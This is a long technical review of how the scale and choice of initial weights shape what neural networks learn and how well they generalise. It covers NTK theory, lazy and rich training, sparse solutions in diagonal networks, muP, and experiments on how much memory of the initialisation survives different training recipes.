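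These results support the bias account, since the chaotic networks fitted their training data perfectly. They also change the interpretation of Schoenholz and colleagues' depth limit in the chaotic phase, because networks beyond it can train if the learning rate is low enough, but they learn nothing that carries over to new images. However, the effect is extreme, so we can infer little from it about small changes of scale near the critical line.

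The kernel also lets us compare gradient descent with the function prior. In an infinitely wide network, the covariance K describes the prior completely, and conditioning the prior on the training data by Bayes' rule gives the same prediction formula with K in place of Θ. In the chaotic phase, the Bayesian predictions fade more slowly with depth, because K does not contain the exploding gradients that enlarge p. With the values in the table, their depth scale is 9.5 layers, compared with 5 for gradient descent. Xiao and colleagues found the same difference on CIFAR-10, where the Bayesian predictions were more accurate in deeper networks. Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD roughly follows the prior in ten-layer networks therefore doesn't extend to very deep, wide chaotic networks.

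### How pooling changes the balance

The last convolutional layer produces a set of values at each position in the image. Flattening gives each position its own output weights, while global average pooling first averages the values over all positions. At great depth, the kernel of a flattened convolutional network becomes almost identical to that of a fully connected one. Training then leads both to nearly the same function, so the convolutional network loses the benefit of its structure. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why, in the 2018 experiments with evenly spread filters, test accuracy fell towards that of a fully connected network as depth increased.

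The kernel of a pooled network compares every position in one image with every position in the other. When both images are the same, only d of these d² pairs match a position with itself, so pooling divides p − r by d. On the critical line, this raises κ to (md + 2)/2. With m = 20 images and d = 36 positions, κ is 361 with pooling and 11 with flattening.

In the chaotic phase, pooling over d positions makes predictions on new inputs d times larger. With 36 positions and a depth scale of 5 layers, this lets the network generalise when it is about 18 layers deeper. In the ordered phase, pooling makes the patterns that are already slow to learn take d times longer. When Xiao and colleagues calculated test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the kernels, they found a band of settings in the ordered phase where flattening did much better than pooling, although pooling usually helps image classifiers.

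### When the kernel keeps the correlations between inputs

Xiao and colleagues' critical line requires random biases in a tanh network, since q* would otherwise be zero. Combette and colleagues studied its end point, where σ_w = 1 and there are no biases, and found a different result. As depth grows, the NTK between two inputs becomes proportional to the correlation ρ between their final pre-activations:

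Θ(x, x′) → ρ(x, x′)/A,

where A is 2 for tanh and 1 for sine.

The slow fading of the signal produces this result. In a tanh network, the variance after l layers is about 1/(2l), so the covariance between two inputs is about ρ/(2l). The squared gradient at layer l is about l/L times its value at the last layer, L. Multiplying the two gives each layer's contribution to the kernel, ρ/(2L), which doesn't depend on l, so the contributions of all L layers add up to ρ/2. The vanishing Jacobian that rules out isometry at this point therefore also keeps the kernel steady.

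In the two-example formula, the prediction for a new input becomes

(ρ₁ − ρ₂) / (1 − ρ₁₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are its correlations with the two examples and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between them. Extra depth no longer makes the prediction fade. Elsewhere on the critical line, r approaches a third of p for every pair of inputs, and the differences that predictions depend on become relatively smaller with depth.

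The setting that preserves information therefore also determines what the network learns. If the inputs are small, their correlations barely change from layer to layer, and the NTK is almost the kernel of linear regression on inputs rescaled to equal length. The network first learns label patterns that follow the data's main directions of variation. Combette and colleagues point out that a nearly linear network preserves similarities but can't build useful structure that the inputs lack. A 1,000-layer network in this regime would learn roughly what a linear model learns. An exactly linear kernel also can't fit arbitrary labels when there are more examples than numbers in each input, so preserving information guarantees neither easy training nor good generalisation.

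Larger inputs pass through the curved parts of tanh and make the network less linear. They also push the correlations between different inputs towards zero, even at the critical point. Combette and colleagues therefore recommend normalising the inputs, so choosing an initialisation also means choosing an input scale.

The encoding of the inputs also affects what a network learns first. Networks often learn slow variations in a function before rapid ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Combette and colleagues considered a dataset that encodes a single number as many random sine waves. The theory predicts that the network first learns frequencies near the centre of the waves' frequency distribution, which are low frequencies if the centre is zero. This preference comes from the data's encoding, and the critical initialisation preserves it.

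Combette and colleagues checked their formula for the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in orthogonally initialised networks with 128 layers of 256 units. The NTK values plotted against the final correlations followed the predicted lines, with slope 1 for sine and ½ for tanh. With Gaussian weights, the NTK varied more from draw to draw as depth grew relative to width. These checks concern the NTK before training, so they don't show how well the trained networks generalise. As practical support, Combette and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which critical initialisation improved results for sine networks that represent images or physical fields as functions of coordinates. The standard initialisation for such networks is chaotic. The theory does not yet cover ReLU, convolutions or skip connections.

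### Does the theory hold for networks of finite width?

With a fixed kernel, training only reweights features present at the start. An infinitely wide network in this limit doesn't learn new features, as *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen and Misof, 2025) notes. Networks whose features change need a different theory.

Seleznova and Kutyniok tested both assumptions of NTK theory, that the kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights and that it stays fixed during training. To test the first, they drew 200 sets of weights for each of many tanh and ReLU networks, with widths from 50 to 500. In the ordered phase, the kernel varied little between draws at any depth. In the chaotic phase, the mean of its square, divided by the square of its mean, grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Near the edge of chaos, the kernel's standard deviation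 was smaller than its mean but not negligible.

To test the second assumption, they trained networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images and measured how much the kernel matrix changed relative to its initial size. The change was small in the ordered phase, intermediate near the edge of chaos, and large in the chaotic phase, where it increased with depth. NTK theory therefore describes chaotic networks only when they are shallow compared with their width.

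Part of the contrast may come from the learning rate, which was 0.00001 for every network so that none exceeded its predicted limit. Ordered networks could have used a much higher rate. Most of those with 20 or more layers never reached a low training loss, so their kernels had little chance to change.

The theory is thus least reliable for deep chaotic networks, where its prediction is strongest. Xiao and colleagues observed the predicted failure in finite networks trained by SGD, so the failure doesn't depend on assuming a fixed kernel. But the kernel may not fully explain it, and a network narrow enough for its kernel to change a lot might generalise differently.

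Corrections for finite width can extend the theory to narrower networks. Guillen and Misof calculated the first-order corrections to the NTK's statistics, and their results matched randomly drawn networks down to widths of about 20. For ReLU, they proved that the average kernel value of an input with itself needs no correction.

How well a fixed kernel predicts also depends on the architecture. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues ran a large set of experiments comparing infinite-width kernels with trained finite-width networks. The kernels did better than fully connected networks but worse than convolutional ones. The Bayesian kernel K also frequently beat the NTK, so the advantage Xiao and colleagues found for K is not confined to very deep chaotic networks.

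## How can the size of the initial weights change which solution is learned?

Large initial weights can keep a network's features almost fixed during training at any width, so the fixed features that NTK theory assumes don't require infinite width. The initial scale therefore affects whether training builds new features or only reweights random ones. Both kinds of training can fit the same data perfectly yet produce different functions.

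### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared a network f with its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around its initial weights w₀:

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Every network stays close to its linearisation for the first few small steps. Training is lazy if the network stays close to its linearisation until the end, so the derivatives act as a fixed set of features. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the derivatives, so the features adapt to the data.

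A model with two weights, a and b, and output a² − b² can train in either way. Suppose the correct output is 1 and both weights start at s, which makes the initial output 0. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps ab constant, so s determines where training ends. With s = 10, training ends at about a = 10.025 and b = 9.975. The output's derivatives, 2a and −2b, change by only 0.25%, so training is lazy. With s = 0.1, training ends at about a = 1 and b = 0.01, and the derivative with respect to a grows tenfold.

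Large weights make the output more sensitive, so a smaller relative movement is enough to fit the data. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues proved that training is lazy when the following ratio is much smaller than 1:

(initial error × curvature) / slope²

The slope and curvature are the sizes of the first and second derivatives, respectively. In the two-weight model the ratio is 1/(4s²), which is 0.0025 for s = 10 and 25 for s = 0.1. Multiplying any model's output by α multiplies both slope and curvature by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α if the initial error doesn't grow. Multiplying all the weights of a q-layer ReLU network without biases by λ has the same effect as multiplying its output by λ^q. To keep the initial error from growing, Chizat and colleagues either paired units so that their outputs cancelled at the start or subtracted the initial output.

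In their experiments, lazy training generalised worse. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, labelled by a network with three hidden units. Test loss rose with the scale of the initial weights, even when they used the lowest test loss reached during training.

Their results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. A wide version of VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, had a test accuracy of 89.7% with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training. But training accuracy also fell, from 99.9% to 61.0%, even though Chizat and colleagues had chosen the learning rate separately for each kind of training. It fell because the linearised problem was badly conditioned. The gap in test accuracy therefore at least partly reflects poor trainability, and doesn't isolate the effect of a bias towards particular solutions.

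### Two solutions to one equation

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, isolated the bias in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A diagonal linear network computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, like ordinary linear regression, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

All the weights start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero. The network can represent every linear function at any value of α, and α affects only the path training takes.

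Suppose there is one training example, with input (2, 1) and label 2. A perfect fit requires

2β₁ + β₂ = 2,

which has infinitely many solutions. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the coefficients follow

β₁ = 2α² sinh(2ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(ν),

where sinh(ν) = (e^ν − e^(−ν))/2 and ν grows from zero until the equation holds. If α is large, ν stays small and sinh is almost a straight line. The coefficients then keep the 2:1 ratio of the inputs and end near (0.8, 0.4). If α is tiny, ν has to become large, and sinh(2ν) grows much faster than sinh(ν). Training then ends near (1, 0).

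The table gives the solution for several initial scales. The last column gives β₂, which is also the prediction for the new input (0, 1).

| Initial weights α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.3 | 0.873 | 0.253 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Every row fits the training example perfectly, so the differences come only from inductive bias. The least-squares solution (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The sparse solution (1, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values and ignores the second input.

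Woodworth and colleagues proved that, with any number of inputs and examples, a perfectly fitted network has the smallest possible value of

α² × [q(β₁/α²) + q(β₂/α²) + …], where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, which gives the least-squares preference. Far from zero, it grows roughly as |z| log|z|, which gives the sparse preference. This is similar to choosing the weights closest to the starting point that fit the data, but those weights would approach the sparse solution much faster as α shrinks.

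Reaching the sparse solution can require extremely small initial weights. If the training input is (2, 1.8) instead of (2, 1), the two coefficients are almost equally useful for fitting the data. Starting at α = 0.01 then gives about (0.73, 0.30), and reducing β₂ to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues found that networks with three or more layers approach the sparse solution at much larger initial scales.

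The better preference depends on the target. If only r of the target's d coefficients are nonzero, the sparse solution needs on the order of r × log d examples to generalise, while the least-squares solution needs on the order of d. However, the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero, so training starts slowly from very small weights. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest initial scale that still generalises well. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were at the edge of the lazy regime.

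In classification, the outcome also depends on how long training continues. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied the exponential loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches zero. They found that the change from lazy to rich training depends on both the initial scale and how far training reduces the loss. Some of the theoretical limits are reached only at extremely low training losses.

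### Larger first-layer weights can cause memorisation

Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, found that the scale of the initial weights had a strong effect in networks that fit real images perfectly. Their main network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with a sine activation function. They varied the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian from which they drew the first layer's weights, and always used Glorot's rule for the second layer. They trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, without weight decay or dropout, until training accuracy reached 100%.

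As σ increased, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell until the network did no better than guessing. The same happened on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

The hidden layer explains why. If each unit also has a random phase, the average similarity between the hidden activations for inputs x and x′ is proportional to

exp(−σ² × ‖x − x′‖² / 2).

For two images a distance of 10 apart, the exponential is 0.995 when σ = 0.01 and about 2 × 10⁻²² when σ = 1. At the larger scale, a training step on one image hardly affects the output for any other. Xiao and colleagues found the same failure in very deep chaotic networks, but here it happens with only one hidden layer.

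To check whether a poorly chosen learning rate could explain the memorisation, Mehta and colleagues varied the first layer's rate over a wide range at σ = 1. The network kept memorising until the rate was too high for it to fit the training data. This is good evidence for the bias account, although the scale is extreme. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, Glorot's rule would give this layer a standard deviation of about 0.022, so σ = 1 is about 45 times larger.

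With ReLU, test accuracy also fell as σ grew, but it levelled off well above chance. Scaling this network's first layer only scales the output, so Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss function. With ten classes and outputs near zero, cross-entropy gives every class a probability of 0.1. All the images in a class then produce the same gradient at the output: −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. With very large outputs, the network initially gives nearly all the probability to an arbitrary class for each image. The gradient is then close to zero if that class is correct and otherwise depends on which wrong class it is, so images of the same class no longer push the weights in a common direction.

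In Mingard and colleagues' *Peer Review File*, by contrast, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy still generalised well from large initial weights. The inputs were short bit strings rather than photographs, which may explain the difference.

### High frequencies that remain after training

Parts of the initial function can also remain after training. In *How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, Ramasinghe, Mac Donald and colleagues (2023) described functions by their frequencies, which measure how rapidly the output varies with the input. They proved that, for any network trained by gradient descent with very small steps, sufficiently high frequencies change arbitrarily slowly. If the initial function contains such frequencies, training may fit the data by adjusting the low ones and leave the high ones in place. The theorem gives no threshold for how high is sufficient, so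 they tested this in experiments.

In one experiment, ReLU networks with four layers of 256 units were trained on a few points from a slow sine wave. A network that started from Glorot weights learned the slow wave. Another copy was trained first on a wave ten times faster, then on the same points. It also reached zero training error on the points, but it kept the fast wave and oscillated between the points.

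Networks with a bell-shaped activation function also learned different solutions from two random initialisations. Glorot weights gave an initial function with high frequencies and a rough final fit, while weights drawn from N(0, 0.03) gave a smooth fit. If 0.03 is the standard deviation, these weights are about half the size that Glorot's rule gives between layers of 256 units, which is closer to an ordinary initial scale than the extreme settings of Mehta and colleagues. But low initial frequencies don't guarantee a smooth fit. In *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, a network of the same kind was first trained on a constant, which removed its high frequencies, and it still learned a rough function.

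Ramasinghe and colleagues created high frequencies in image classifiers by first training them on random labels, as Liu and colleagues had done with ResNet18. They compared this start with ordinary random initialisation in nine architectures on three datasets, running each setting five times without data augmentation. Training accuracy was 100% in every case, but test accuracy was always lower after the random-label start. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent.

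| Network | Ordinary start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.7 | 80.9 |
| VGG16 | 88.2 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2 | 62.7 |
| ConvMixer | 86.7 | 49.3 |

Having to unlearn wrong labels doesn't seem to cause the gap in test accuracy. When Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained two of the networks on swapped labels, test accuracy afterwards was close to that from an ordinary start. They acknowledge, however, that training on random labels may do other harm besides adding high frequencies. Ravichandran (2023) notes in *Learning from Setbacks* that other researchers have reported benefits from it. The classifier results give one accuracy per start, not accuracies across a range of learning rates, so they can't show how much of the gap depends on the learning rate. Since these starting weights came from training, they are weaker evidence about the scale of random initial weights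 than the results of Mehta and colleagues.

### Small weights make neurons line up

When the initial weights are very small, neurons in the same layer tend to form groups with similar outputs. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) call this condensation in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. Early in training the neurons align in a few directions, and the number of groups grows as the network fits finer details.

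A two-layer tanh network shows how the alignment begins. The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is the unit's output weight multiplied by a sum over the training examples. Each term in the sum contains the example's input, its error and the slope of tanh at that unit. If all the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero and every slope is close to 1, so the sum is nearly the same for all units. Their incoming weights therefore move along the same line, in a direction that depends on the sign of each unit's output weight. This shared movement soon becomes larger than the random starting weights. Large starting weights would mostly keep their original directions.

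Two ReLU units whose incoming weights point in the same direction can be merged into one without changing the function, so a condensed wide network behaves like a narrower one. This resembles the problem of identical starting weights, but the units aren't exact copies and can separate later.

Xu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST from very small weights until it reached 100% training accuracy. By then, its 32 filters had gathered into two opposite directions, an effect called condensation, and its test accuracy was 97.62%. This shows that a strongly condensed network can generalise well. But the experiment didn't include the same network trained from larger weights, so it can't show whether condensation improved test accuracy.

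They also describe when condensation occurs in very wide two-layer ReLU networks. If all the weights start with the same standard deviation β, the outcome depends on how fast β shrinks as the number of hidden units, m, grows. If β shrinks more slowly than 1/√m, the incoming weights barely change relative to their initial size, and training is lazy. If β shrinks faster, the relative change in these weights grows without limit and the neurons condense.

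Under their more general formula, which allows a different scale in each layer, the standard He and Glorot rules give different results. He's rule gives the output weights a standard deviation proportional to 1/√m, but the scale of the incoming weights depends only on the number of inputs, which puts the network on the lazy side. Glorot's rule also counts the number of outputs, so the incoming weights shrink as 1/√m too, and the network lies on the boundary. Xu and colleagues recommend tuning the exponent of m, since the built-in rules of common software libraries fix it at ½.

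### How far features move in a wide network

These limits assume one learning rate for all layers, but the rate also affects how far features move. Initial weights of size 1/√n keep a pre-activation near 1 in size because its n random terms partly cancel. Training updates depend on the data, so the terms they add can all have the same sign. An update of size 1/n to every weight can then change the pre-activation by n × 1/n = 1.

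At a width of 10,000, the initial weights are about 0.01, and changing each by 0.0001 can be enough to transform the features. The initial variance sets the starting size of the pre-activations but not the size of the updates, so it can't determine how much the features will change.

Yang and Hu introduced maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). It sets each layer's initial variance and learning rate together, so that the change in every layer's features neither vanishes nor explodes as the width grows. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares μP with the standard parametrisation. The table gives the scaling with width n for SGD when updates align fully with the data. It includes any constant multipliers in the weights and leaves out factors that don't depend on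 n.

| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | √n | n |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

The initial variances differ only in the output layer, where μP makes the weights smaller by a further factor of √n.

Most training recipes use the same learning rate for every layer. In the standard parametrisation, the output layer then limits this rate to about 1/n, where n is the network's width. At a width of 10,000, the hidden features change by only about 1% of what separate rates would allow. Raising the rate to 1/√n would fix this, but the output could then change by a factor of order 100 in one step. This limit on the learning rate is why very wide standard networks become lazy. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width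 Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, at infinite width, networks trained with μP can learn features and still reach a global minimum of the loss.

Ordinary networks are far from the infinite-width limit. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that standard networks do learn features in practice, probably because their width is finite and their learning rates are higher than the infinite-width theory permits. Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, and found that with Adam, the standard parametrisation did better than μP once each layer had its own suitably scaled learning rate. A smaller initial output is therefore not essential for learning features. They compared overall performance, so their results don't show whether the two parametrisations lead to different solutions at equal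 training loss.

Variance-preserving rules constrain the weights in each layer but do not fix the scale of the output. In a ReLU classifier of width 1,024 with He initialisation in every hidden layer, dividing the output by 32 gives the output scale of μP, while multiplying it by 100 and subtracting the initial output pushes training towards the lazy regime. Neither change affects the hidden activations before training, and χ₁ remains 1. The gradients in all hidden layers change by a common factor, so none vanishes relative to the others. By the criteria of signal-propagation theory, all three networks are therefore equally good starting points. But in the ReLU networks of Mehta and colleagues, changing the output scale alone lowered test accuracy at 100% training accuracy.

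## How much of the initial preference survives training?

Many of the experiments linking the initial scale to generalisation stop training as soon as the network fits the training data perfectly, or use plain gradient descent with a small learning rate. Practical recipes add larger steps, weight decay, data augmentation or adaptive optimisers, and any of these might remove the effect. Das and colleagues measured how much of it remains under different recipes. They define initialisation memory as the dependence of the trained network's performance on σ_w. To measure it, they train the same network from many initial scales, average the test accuracy over random seeds at each scale, and take the difference between the highest and lowest averages, which they call the spread.

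### One network, 25 initial scales

In the main experiment, Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small residual classifier with batch normalisation, on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. The initial weights had variance σ_w²/n, where n is the fan-in, so σ_w = 1 is LeCun's rule and σ_w ≈ 1.41 is He's. They varied σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1 and combined each value with five batch sizes, from 16 to 256, and five optimisers: SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon (which makes each matrix's update nearly orthogonal). With ten seeds per setting, this came to 6,250 runs. Each run lasted 300 epochs without data augmentation, and the learning rate started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. They tested each network at the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

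The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for a batch size of 128.

| Optimiser | σ_w = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 85.0 | 72.7 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Adam | 86.9 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 86.1 | 84.5 |

SGD reached at least 99.5% average training accuracy at every initialisation scale, yet its test accuracy had a spread of 26.5 points across scales, so the gap reflects a difference in inductive bias. The effect also appears at ordinary scales, where reducing σ_w from 1 to 0.5 raised test accuracy by five points. Over all 25 scales, the spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Momentum cut SGD's spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points at a batch size of 16 but barely reduced it at 128.

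SGD needed at least seven times as many epochs to fit the labels from σ_w = 2.5 as from σ_w = 0.1. To test whether unfinished training explained the spread, Das and colleagues trained with SGD for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The spread was still 21.9 points at a batch size of 16 and about 26 points at 128, though they ran this test with only one seed.

The choice of epoch matters more for Adam. At a batch size of 16, its validation loss was lowest after about six epochs, before the network had fitted the training labels. The small spread of 1.6 points across initial scales is therefore between networks that did not fit those labels equally well. The scale still made little difference after all 300 epochs, when validation accuracy was 87.9% starting from σ_w = 0.1 and 88.6% starting from σ_w = 2.5.

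### Which recipes remove the dependence?

Das and colleagues chose the low learning rate to make the effect visible. They also ran SGD at higher rates, with and without an L2 penalty, which adds the squared weights to the loss and acts as weight decay under SGD. The table gives some of the spreads in percentage points, half of them from a single seed and the rest from ten seeds.

| Starting learning rate | L2 penalty | Batch size 16 | Batch size 128 |
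|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| 0.01 | none | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | none | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A standard ResNet recipe removed the dependence. It used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, an L2 penalty of 0.0005, and random crops and flips, for 200 epochs. At a batch size of 128, test accuracy was 94.2%, the highest in the study, from both σ_w = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5. At a batch size of 16, the same recipe was unstable, and some seeds nearly diverged in the first epoch.

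With SGD at a batch size of 128, crops and flips alone reduced the spread from 26.5 to 18.9 points. This comparison is less informative because the network initialised with σ_w = 2.5 reached only 76% training accuracy.

In deeper networks, a large σ_w also made the training data harder to fit. At a batch size of 128, SGD's spread was 24.2 points for a 56-layer ResNet and 20.4 points for a 110-layer one, both slightly less than ResNet-9's. The 56-layer network's training accuracy fell from 82% at σ_w = 0.1 to 61% at σ_w = 2.5, while its test accuracy fell from 71% to 47%, so its spread reflects trainability as well as bias.

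Factors other than depth could also explain why the deeper networks failed to fit their labels. These networks averaged their final features over the image, while ResNet-9 took the maximum. When Das and colleagues gave ResNet-9 average pooling, it too failed at σ_w = 1.8 and above. The 56-layer network also had about an eighth as many parameters as ResNet-9. The runs with deeper networks used early stopping, which may have ended training while they were still learning slowly.

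### Why small steps preserve the initial scale

Das and colleagues explain these differences with a network of two weights, a and b, whose output is ab. The loss is (ab − 1)², so any pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. The gradient is gb for a and ga for b, where g = 2(ab − 1).

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga. By the chain rule, a² and b² both change at the rate −2gab, so a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

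Starting from a = 1 and b = 6, this difference is 1 − 36 = −35. Training ends where ab = 1 and a² − b² is still −35, at about a = 0.17 and b = 5.92. The squared norm of the final weights is

a² + b² = √(35² + 4) ≈ 35.06,

whereas the smallest possible solution, a = b = 1, has a squared norm of 2. Three features of ordinary training break this conservation:

- **Weight decay.** Each step multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The difference a² − b² therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ)² per step.
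- **Finite, noisy steps.** A gradient step of ordinary size multiplies the difference by 1 − η²g². At the start g is 10, so the first step changes the difference from −35 to −34.65 when η = 0.01, and to −29.4 when η = 0.04. With a fixed target of 1, the shrinkage stops once ab = 1, because g is then zero. Das and colleagues added noise by cycling the target through 0, 1 and 2. Even at ab = 1, the targets 0 and 2 then give g = ±2, and each such step multiplies the difference by 1 − 4η². After enough steps, it was close to zero at both learning rates.
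- **Adaptive scaling.** Because Adam rescales each gradient, its first step moves both weights by about η, although one gradient is six times the other. This changes the difference by about 10η. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the total change under gradient descent but leaves it about the same under Adam.

In this model, Adam's adaptive scaling brought the difference close to zero only when combined with noise. Without noise, Adam moved it from −35 to about −27 before the gradient vanished.

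All these end points have ab = 1, so they compute the same function. The model therefore shows that the final weights can depend on the initial weights, but not that the predictions can. In Woodworth and colleagues' diagonal networks, the predictions can too, because a similar conserved quantity determines which function training reaches, out of the many that fit the data.

### Three clocks for the loss of initialisation memory

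From these rates, Das and colleagues derive three quantities that grow during training, which they call clocks. Here b is the batch size, and each sum runs over all training steps:

- for noisy SGD steps, (1/b) × sum of η²
- for weight decay, λ × sum of η
- for adaptive scaling, sum of η.

The initial scale should stop mattering once the relevant clock is large enough. With 40,000 images and a batch size of 128, 300 epochs contain 93,750 steps. Ignoring the gradual fall in the learning rate, the SGD clock at η = 0.001 reaches

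93,750 × 0.001² / 128 ≈ 0.0007.

After 5,000 epochs it is still only 0.012, which agrees with the persistence of the gap.

The results with an L2 penalty support the weight-decay clock. At a batch size of 128, η = 0.01 with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.001 with λ = 0.01 both give a clock of 0.94, and their spreads were similar, at 17.4 and 18.5 points. Raising the clock to 4.7 reduced the spread to 0.9 points.

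The evidence for the SGD clock is weaker. For a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps is proportional to 1/b, so the clock depends only on the ratio η/b. Most of the runs therefore can't show whether the accumulated effect of many steps matters or just the size of each noisy step. The long run at a batch size of 16 helps separate them. Its clock reached 0.78, compared with about 1.8 for the 300-epoch run at η = 0.01, allowing for the falling learning rate. The clocks differ by little more than a factor of two, but the spreads were 21.9 and 9.7 points. This is probably because the clock leaves out the size of the gradients, which are small once a network fits its labels, so further steps achieve little.

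*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) expresses the final weights under AdamW as a weighted sum of the initial weights and all later updates. The initial weights are multiplied by the product of 1 − ηλ over all steps, which is about e^(−T), where T is the weight-decay clock. At T = 3, this leaves about 5% of each initial weight. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the same sum as a moving average in which recent updates count most.

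The averaging period is 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), language-model training typically uses λ = 0.1, which would give a period of about 33,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, for example. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* calculates that a 124-million-parameter language model still contained part of its initial weights at the end of training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, even the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing. Initial weights and early updates that have decayed can still influence the final model, because they affect the path of later training.

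### Memory of a function or of a step size?

The two-weight model has no normalisation, but every network in the study does, and this changes what σ_w means. Multiplying all the weights entering a batch-normalised unit by a constant c multiplies its pre-activations, their mean and their standard deviation by c. Batch normalisation cancels c, so the output stays the same. Weights with this property are called scale-invariant.

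With normalisation, the size of the weights still affects training, as *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) points out, because multiplying the weights by c divides their gradient by c. If the weights double, each SGD step is half as long and the weight vector is twice as long, so the step turns the vector a quarter as much. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the vector's length. Raising σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 makes the initial weights 25 times larger, so the effective learning rate starts 625 times lower.

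*On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) proves that, in networks where every weight is scale-invariant, multiplying the initial weights by c has exactly the same effect on the functions SGD passes through as dividing the learning rate by c² and multiplying the weight decay by c². In these networks, σ_w has no effect on the function prior.

ResNet-9 nearly meets this condition. According to *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020), the last linear layer is normally an exception because no normalisation follows it. A larger σ_w therefore also enlarges the initial outputs, which harmed generalisation in Mehta and colleagues' ReLU networks.

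If σ_w acts mainly through the effective learning rate, runs with the same η/σ_w² should reach similar accuracy. Das and colleagues' results can be used to check this. The table lists all their SGD settings with a batch size of 128 and no L2 penalty, sorted by this ratio.

| η/σ_w² | Learning rate η | σ_w | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | 0.001 | 2.5 | 58.6 |
| 0.00031 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 62.0 |
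| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 67.5 |
| 0.0016 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.0031 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 67.8 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 72.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 75.6 |
| 0.016 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.031 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 81.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 82.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 85.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 84.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 88.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 84.1 |

Accuracy rises almost steadily with the ratio until the last row, although the rows mix three learning rates and five initial scales. The two settings with a ratio of 0.1 differ a hundredfold in learning rate but by only 0.2 points in accuracy. Similar ratios don't always give similar accuracy, though. Of the runs with ratios of 0.0031 and 0.004, for example, the one with the larger σ_w was five points worse, perhaps because of the last layer. At a batch size of 16, accuracy follows the ratio in a similar way for the two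 lower learning rates. Runs at a learning rate of 0.1 do worse than the ratio predicts, but they averaged only 91% training accuracy.

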